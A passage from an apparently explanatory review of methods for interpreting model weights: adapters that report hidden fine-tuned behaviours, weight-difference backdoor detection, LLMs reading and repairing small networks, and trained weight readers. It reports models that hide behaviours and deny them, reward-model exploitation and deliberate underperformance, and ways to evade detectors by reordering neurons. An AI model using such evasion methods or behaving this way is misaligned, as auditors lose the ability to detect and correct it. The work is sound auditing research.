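where q is the question and y_i the correct answer. Only α changes. The question and the base weights are the same for every copy, so the adapter can give different correct answers only by making use of the effects of τ_i.

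A second adapter learned to report a news headline after the model had trained on 100 stories about the event. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct answer.

| Model | Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
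| Gemma3-4B | Trained on topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | Trained on headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on the kind of change it was trained on and was nearly useless on the other kind. The topic adapter did work on a new type of trigger, an invisible character at the start of the message, where it scored 4.66.

DIT could not identify the triggers. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the three-digit code got none of 100 right on any of five models. One possible reason is that the model can report a topic by activating a version of the hidden behaviour, but to report a trigger it would have to work backwards from the circuit that detects it. That can be as hard as reversing a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse.

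DIT produces its descriptions by running a model whose altered weights act on the question to produce activations. The adapter changes the calculation, and the model generates an answer token by token. The model never receives the numbers in τ_i as text or data to inspect. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter learns to interpret weights or activations, but in either case the answer can be false.

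More varied training helps with the narrowness. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on several hundred fine-tunes from six categories, including backdoors and harmful role-play. The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have a concerning behaviour and to deny it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter and had ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, accuracy on behaviours similar to the training examples rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion.

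The reports can still leave out the most important fact about a model or include a false one. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, its reports covered 16 of 52 habits but never the aim behind them. In another test with a similar adapter, 33% of answers contained a claim of deliberate underperformance when the models were deliberately underperforming, and 16% did when they were not.

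### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

Weight arithmetic starts from a behaviour that the researchers choose. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and another to show its opposite. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction for the trait is

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting one fine-tune's weight changes from the other's removes the changes they share, such as those due to the format of the training data. If the two changes were (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1), the difference w would be (0, 4, 0). Adding a multiple of w to a related model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

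In one set of experiments, researchers instructed a model to show a trait or its opposite, then used its answers, without the instructions, as fine-tuning data. On tests of flattery unlike the training examples, changing the weights worked better than adding a fixed vector to the activations, especially for changing the content of answers as well as their tone. Another test used a model trained on maths problems with no examples of refusal. Adding a refusal direction to its weights made it decline harmful requests phrased like maths problems, which the activation method failed to do. Mixing refusals into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

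The same direction can help detect a trait. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between a direction for "evil" behaviour and the weight changes from other fine-tunes. Some of these fine-tunes had caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished the misaligned fine-tunes from harmless ones, without requiring a prompt that made the model misbehave. However, the experiment compared weights before and after training, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would catch a trait as it emerges. The method also reduces the whole weight change to one number and covers only traits for which someone has built a direction.

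### When the comparison breaks down

All of these methods need the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base. Detection was still perfect for some backdoored models but close to chance for others. Even with the right base model, an attacker can spoil the subtraction by reordering the neurons. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of their whale model, its behaviour stayed exactly the same, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to 101.

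The difference also leaves out any behaviour that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two concerning behaviours. When fine-tuning added them after the adapter's training, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the base model had them from the start, the rates were 8% and 10%.

A second assumption is that the important change lies in a few strong directions of the matrices under study. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another whale model by changing only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the matrices that write to it stayed identical to the base model's. The highest-ranked whale word fell to rank 261. Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text still found this backdoor, but they usually missed backdoors trained to leave no trace in those activations or outputs.

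The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate data instead. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined only the top four directions per matrix, but the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts in Zhong and Raghunathan's example was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Keeping more directions reduces the risk of missing something but gives the auditor more to interpret.

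Finally, interpreting a weight change requires some understanding of the original model. In the small matrix above, fine-tuning makes the layer write (0.6, 0.8) when the input resembles (0.71, 0.71), which is informative only if we know what the two directions represent. WeightWatch gets the meaning of such directions from conversations, the J++ lens from the base model's later layers, and DIT from examples that researchers labelled. Research that Goel and colleagues cite suggests that fine-tuning often adjusts existing abilities instead of creating new ones. In such cases, the weight difference contains the adjustment, but most of the weights that produce the ability are in the base model.

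## Using language models to read weights

Goel and colleagues had to train an adapter before a model could describe its own weight change. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead gave the weights of other networks directly to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them and what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming. They published their results on 2 November. Later that month, in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added controls for guessing.

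Only small networks fit into a prompt as text. Kundu's most compact format that kept three decimal places used about 2.6 tokens per weight, so a model with 752 million parameters would take about 2 billion tokens. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra read raw numbers in only three of the eight experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In the experiments on language models, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and in some it could also run the model on inputs.

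### Naming games, languages and copying heads

In the simplest test, Astra received four networks that play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each network has 17,253 weights. It takes 500 inputs, five for each grid cell, and each input has 32 weights leading to the first hidden layer. Astra named all four games without a list of candidates or any tools.

The prompt made this easier by labelling the channels with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". A reader can measure how strongly the network responds to input i by the length of its row of weights:

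‖w_i‖ = √(w_i1² + w_i2² + … + w_i32²)

In the Breakout network, the largest weights for the agent channel lie along the bottom row of the grid, where the paddle moves. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the sizes of the weights as heatmaps and argues that a person could recognise at least three of the games from them. Astra's achievement was estimating these sizes without running any code. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller open model to interpret the weights in one of the examples, so the ability to interpret weights isn't limited to the largest models.

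The next networks were three transformers of about 7.2 million parameters that predict text one character at a time, trained one each on Python code, Japanese written in Latin letters, and English. Takehi and colleagues removed the embedding and unembedding matrices and gave Astra only the four middle blocks. Astra could analyse the matrices using Python but could not run the network. It named the right language in all six attempts and listed exactly the heads that copy repeated sequences in all three models.

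Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers the copying heads the stronger result because measurements on the running models confirmed them. Astra found them by multiplying matrices, a method Elhage and colleagues had published. Astra's confidence in the languages was only 0.48 to 0.62.

The last two tests were about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Takehi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and made one sycophantic. Given only the weights, Astra picked the wrong copy in all four attempts. When also given the attention patterns on texts Astra had written, it picked the right copy for three out of three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

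### Repeating the tests with Claude

Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made two to five attempts per network or pair in the reading tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Name the training language | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Find the copying heads | Exact for all 3 models | Included the measured head in 15 of 15 |
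| Pick the sycophantic model from weights alone | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |

The two columns do not rank the models, because Kundu trained new networks for these tests and sometimes gave Claude different information. Newer models may also do better. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Downes (2026) quotes the blogger Lex Toumbourou, who found that Claude Fable 5.2 performed much better than Opus 5.5.

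Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers don't show that it could identify the language. It estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two, as one would expect for code full of brackets and symbols, but it explained the difference away. Claude did better on the copying heads. Every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out, although it often included extra heads with low scores.

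The games show a similar split between structure and meaning. Kundu's networks played Atari games using the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a labelled grid. Claude correctly found the bytes with unusually large weights, then identified Pong and Breakout by matching those bytes to published memory maps it remembered. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it recalled no map that fitted them and failed to identify the game in any of its five attempts.

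For the sycophancy test, Kundu gave Claude the embedding matrix and the vocabulary, which both models in a pair shared. Claude used them to compute how strongly each head would copy answer labels such as "A" or "3". Late heads copied labels more strongly in one model of each pair, and Claude reasoned that a sycophant has to repeat the label the user suggested. It's unclear whether Astra had the same matrices, so Claude's task may have been easier. Claude answered correctly twice for each of the three pairs and named the same head both times, so its six correct answers are closer to three independent successes.

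Claude's explanations were less certain than its choices. The heads it picked after seeing attention patterns ranked first or second of 72 for how much more the sycophantic model attended to the user's suggestion. The heads it picked from weights alone ranked tenth or eleventh and failed Kundu's test. These heads may still copy labels as Claude described, but Kundu did not test this by switching them off.

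### Separating reading from guessing

A model can correctly name a network's task without learning anything from the weights if the number of inputs and outputs is enough to identify it. Kundu found this by accident after padding four simple control tasks to eight inputs and four outputs to hide which one a network had learned. A well-known task called LunarLander has that shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks. When Kundu changed the shape to ten inputs and five outputs, which matched a different benchmark, Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

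In the second version, all seven correct answers came from attempts in which Claude noticed that some inputs were unused. In one attempt, it reasoned that an input fixed at zero receives no training signal, so its weights should keep the exact right angles they had before training. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and correctly inferred from the weights that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs.

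Untrained networks with the same architecture can serve as a control for guessing, because a model that relies on shape alone will name a task for them too. Claude recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained, so it was at least using the weights. But random starting weights are easy to recognise. By default, the software library PyTorch draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from between −1/√n and 1/√n (±0.125 for 64 inputs), and Claude often identified untrained networks from such ranges. It passed this control even in the padding experiments, where most of its answers about trained networks were guesses from the shape.

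Another control reorders the hidden units, which leaves the network's function unchanged, so a faithful reading should stay the same. In the Atari test, Claude was right about 6 of 8 reordered networks, a similar rate to its 14 of 20 on the originals. Kundu found this control close to trivial for Claude, which mostly compared whole rows and columns. If an input has weights (3, 0, −4), reordering might turn them into (−4, 3, 0), but the row still has length 5 and the same largest entry. The control can detect a reader that depends on the order of the units, but not one that recognises a familiar task from its inputs and outputs.

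Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received the weights as text, with no tools and no class names. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs whose standard order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Claude found this division in the last layer's weights and named the dataset. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped those four outputs together, but gave them the names that belong to those positions in the standard order. For example, it labelled output 2 "bird", although that output was now "airplane".

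Claude had found the grouping in the weights but supplied the names from memory. A second control also suggests that Claude drew on memory. Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each weight array, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Claude still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Scrambling keeps the sizes of the trained weights, so Claude could not use the weight ranges typical of an untrained network as a clue.

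Claude made more mistakes of this kind on less familiar data. It named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for all three networks that classified fast food. Another network sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs, and gave the label "frog" to an output linked to a feature that was most active on trees.

Claude's local arithmetic was much better. Ahmed stopped training one network after three steps, and Claude inferred from the averages stored in its normalisation layers that it had trained for about three. By default, PyTorch moves such an average a tenth of the way towards the current batch's value at each step, so 0.9³, or 73%, of the starting value remains after three steps. Ahmed concludes that Claude combines calculations near a network's input and output with knowledge of familiar datasets, and found no sign that it traces the computation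 in between. Most of the tests were run only once, and they covered only one language model and small image classifiers.

### Writing and repairing small networks

Both models could also produce weights that worked. In one reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights of a network whose car drove into a ramp and stalled, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Astra also wrote a network from scratch that scored 517 points in a simplified Breakout, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps. In two other games, the longest-trained networks beat Astra's.

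Maier describes the written networks as programs that Astra designed and then translated into weights, which is different from understanding weights that training produced. Kundu's repairs support this distinction. In a task called MountainCar, a car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill, but the trained network only ever pushed right. Claude changed one hidden unit to compute

tanh(1000v)

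where v is the car's velocity. This is almost exactly 1 if v is 0.01 and −1 if v is −0.01. Claude then connected the unit to the outputs so that the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving, a textbook solution. Success rose from 0% to between 99.9% and 100% in all five attempts.

Claude made ten repairs across this network and a LunarLander network. Nine switched off the trained units, and the tenth overrode them with much larger outputs, so none corrected the calculations the networks had learned. Writing a new controller as weights without testing it takes skill, but Claude needed little knowledge of the old weights to do it.

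Feedback helped Claude go beyond textbook knowledge. The best network it produced for Atari's Breakout without test games scored 51 points. When Kundu allowed 25 rounds of test games, two attempts scored 185 and 92. Claude had worked out from the records of play which bytes gave the ball's direction.

### Two repairs of a looping language model

The most widely discussed experiment was on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that can write a long chain of thought before answering. In this "thinking" mode, it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without using gradients, and Kundu gave Claude the same task with the same benchmarks and sampling settings.

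Both models worked from more than the weights. Each could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems, averaging about 64 problems per batch, and see the results.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model changed | MLPs in layers 15 and 19 | Final normalisation and embedding matrix |
| Weights changed | 131,072 | 6,144 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |
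| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% → 67.1% | 11.6% → 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% → 62.3% | 22.2% → 54.2% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% → 33.1% | 93.3% → 32.7% |

Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used the differences between Qwen's activations on them to find a direction d linked to looping. It then subtracted multiples of d from 64 columns of the output matrix in each of two MLPs. Each column has 1,024 entries, which gives 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 changed weights. If neuron i has activation a_i and column w_i, replacing each w_i with w_i − c_i d changes the MLP's output by

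−(Σ_i c_i a_i) d

The edit therefore pushes the residual stream along one fixed direction by an amount that depends on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a form of activation steering, an established technique, in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a considerably more effective direction than Qwen's own long answers. Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have followed much the same steps.

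Claude changed the output stage. In its 50-batch attempt, it multiplied the final normalisation layer's weights by 0.68, which multiplies every logit by 0.68. Scaling the logits by s has the same effect as changing the temperature from T to T/s:

s × z / T = z / (T/s)

With T = 0.6, the effective temperature becomes 0.6/0.68, or about 0.88. The change also strengthens the sampling penalty for repeated tokens relative to the logits.

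Claude also scaled five rows of the embedding matrix, which Qwen reuses to compute its output logits. Qwen usually restarted its reasoning with the word "Wait", so Claude multiplied the rows for four versions of that word by 0.7, which reduces a logit of 20, for example, to 14. It multiplied the row for the end-of-thinking marker by 1.25 to make Qwen stop thinking sooner.

To measure how much of the improvement came from temperature, Kundu tested the normalisation change by itself. This raised the MATH-500 score to 20.9%, accounting for 28% of the total gain. The changes to "Wait" and the end marker added another 37 percentage points. But on IFEval, the temperature change accounted for almost all of the improvement.

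The amount of practice mattered less for Claude than for Astra. Claude reached 51.4% on MATH-500 with ten batches and 55.2% with 25, while Astra reached 12.3% and 14.1%. Each figure comes from one attempt, so luck may explain part of the difference. The conditions also differed. Kundu gave Claude average activations from every layer, which Astra may not have had. Kundu's prompt did not mention looping, while Astra's prompt named it as a possible problem, according to Wang and colleagues.

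### Why different edits gave similar gains

The two edits mainly helped Qwen finish its answers and did not need to make it better at mathematics. In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer the original model finished was correct. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, in one test, the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with thinking switched off, its default setting. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M much, and that model rarely loops. Astra raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, and Claude's edit changed it from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

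A loop depends on a long series of steps, and breaking any one of them may stop it. One can weaken an internal signal for repetition, make "Wait" less likely, or raise the temperature so that sampling leaves the repeated text. Claude's edit does not appear to be equivalent to Astra's. In the activations Kundu recorded, the difference between looping and finished answers was nearly at right angles to the directions for "Wait" and the end marker.

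For a third repair, *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used ordinary gradients to choose and train from 140 to 139,750 weights on the model's own correct answers. The gradients concentrated the edit on one nearly constant entry of the residual stream in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as an edit confined to those entries. Syed's strongest edits scored about 46% on MATH-500, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%, so the two edits do not simply duplicate each other.

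A large gain shows that a change can affect looping, but not where the looping starts. Three explanations placed the fault in the first layers, the middle layers and the output stage respectively, and each led to a successful repair. A researcher who had seen only one of these results might have concluded that it identified the cause.

The edits also left different problems. Claude's 50-batch edit reduced the share of MATH-500 responses that ended in repetition from 89.7% to 7.1%, but about a third of responses still hit the token limit. Most of these were long, non-repeating chains of thought that never reached an answer. Accuracy among the responses that finished fell from 100% to 85.3%, since Qwen was now finishing problems it had never completed before.

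### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for these tasks. Earlier researchers trained models specifically to interpret weights, usually with a narrower aim. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small networks from statistics of their weights, without running the networks. Their predictions explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy, but a single score does not describe what a network has learned.

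In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer more detailed questions. Unlike Diff Interpretation Tuning, their method needs no base model for comparison, and Qwen2.5-3B receives the weights themselves as input. A small learned layer turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector that Qwen2.5-3B can process like a token. A label added to the vector shows which matrix the row came from.

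The reader was first trained to simulate one-layer transformers of about 2,000 parameters that sort four-token sequences into ten classes. It was given a different transformer at each training step, so it could not memorise one set of weights. It learned quite suddenly to calculate dot products. In one exercise, its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%.

The reader failed to simulate a whole MLP in one go. The task was to predict the class from h + MLP(h), where h is the vector entering the MLP, and accuracy levelled off at 45%. A classifier that used only h scored 45.1%, so the reader had apparently learned to rely on h and ignore the MLP's weights.

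Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into steps. The reader did one weight-matrix multiplication at a time, five per forward pass of the small transformer, and ordinary code did the remaining operations and passed on the results. With this help, the reader's predictions for new transformers were 99% accurate. It had learned to multiply by weights it had never seen. But the method is in effect a slow way of running the small transformer on one input at a time, and it doesn't show how the transformer would behave on untested inputs.

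In the second part of the work, the researchers looked for general properties instead. They trained a reader on about 4,400 small transformers with ten kinds of harmless fault, such as dead neurons, which never activate. The reader learned to answer fixed questions about the weights, such as whether the model had dead neurons. None of the training examples contained a backdoor. The researchers then tested the reader on 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score.

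They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The trained reader scored 0.93 on a standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. Its scores on the four types separately ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, which was more consistent than the researchers' best hand-designed statistic, whose scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.93.

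An AUROC of 0.93 still allows many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean models. If 100 of 10,000 models had such a backdoor, an auditor would catch 94 of them but also flag 1,980 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

The reader probably detects statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoor's mechanism. Learning to simulate transformers did not help overall. A reader that started from the simulator's weight-reading layers did better on some questions about attention, but scored 0.73 on the mixed test, compared with 0.81 for a reader that started from scratch.

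Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 400,000 times as many parameters as these small transformers. Kabra and colleagues expect that giving a reader every weight will become impractical beyond a few million parameters. Compressing the weights first might help, but they have not tested whether this would preserve the signs of a backdoor.
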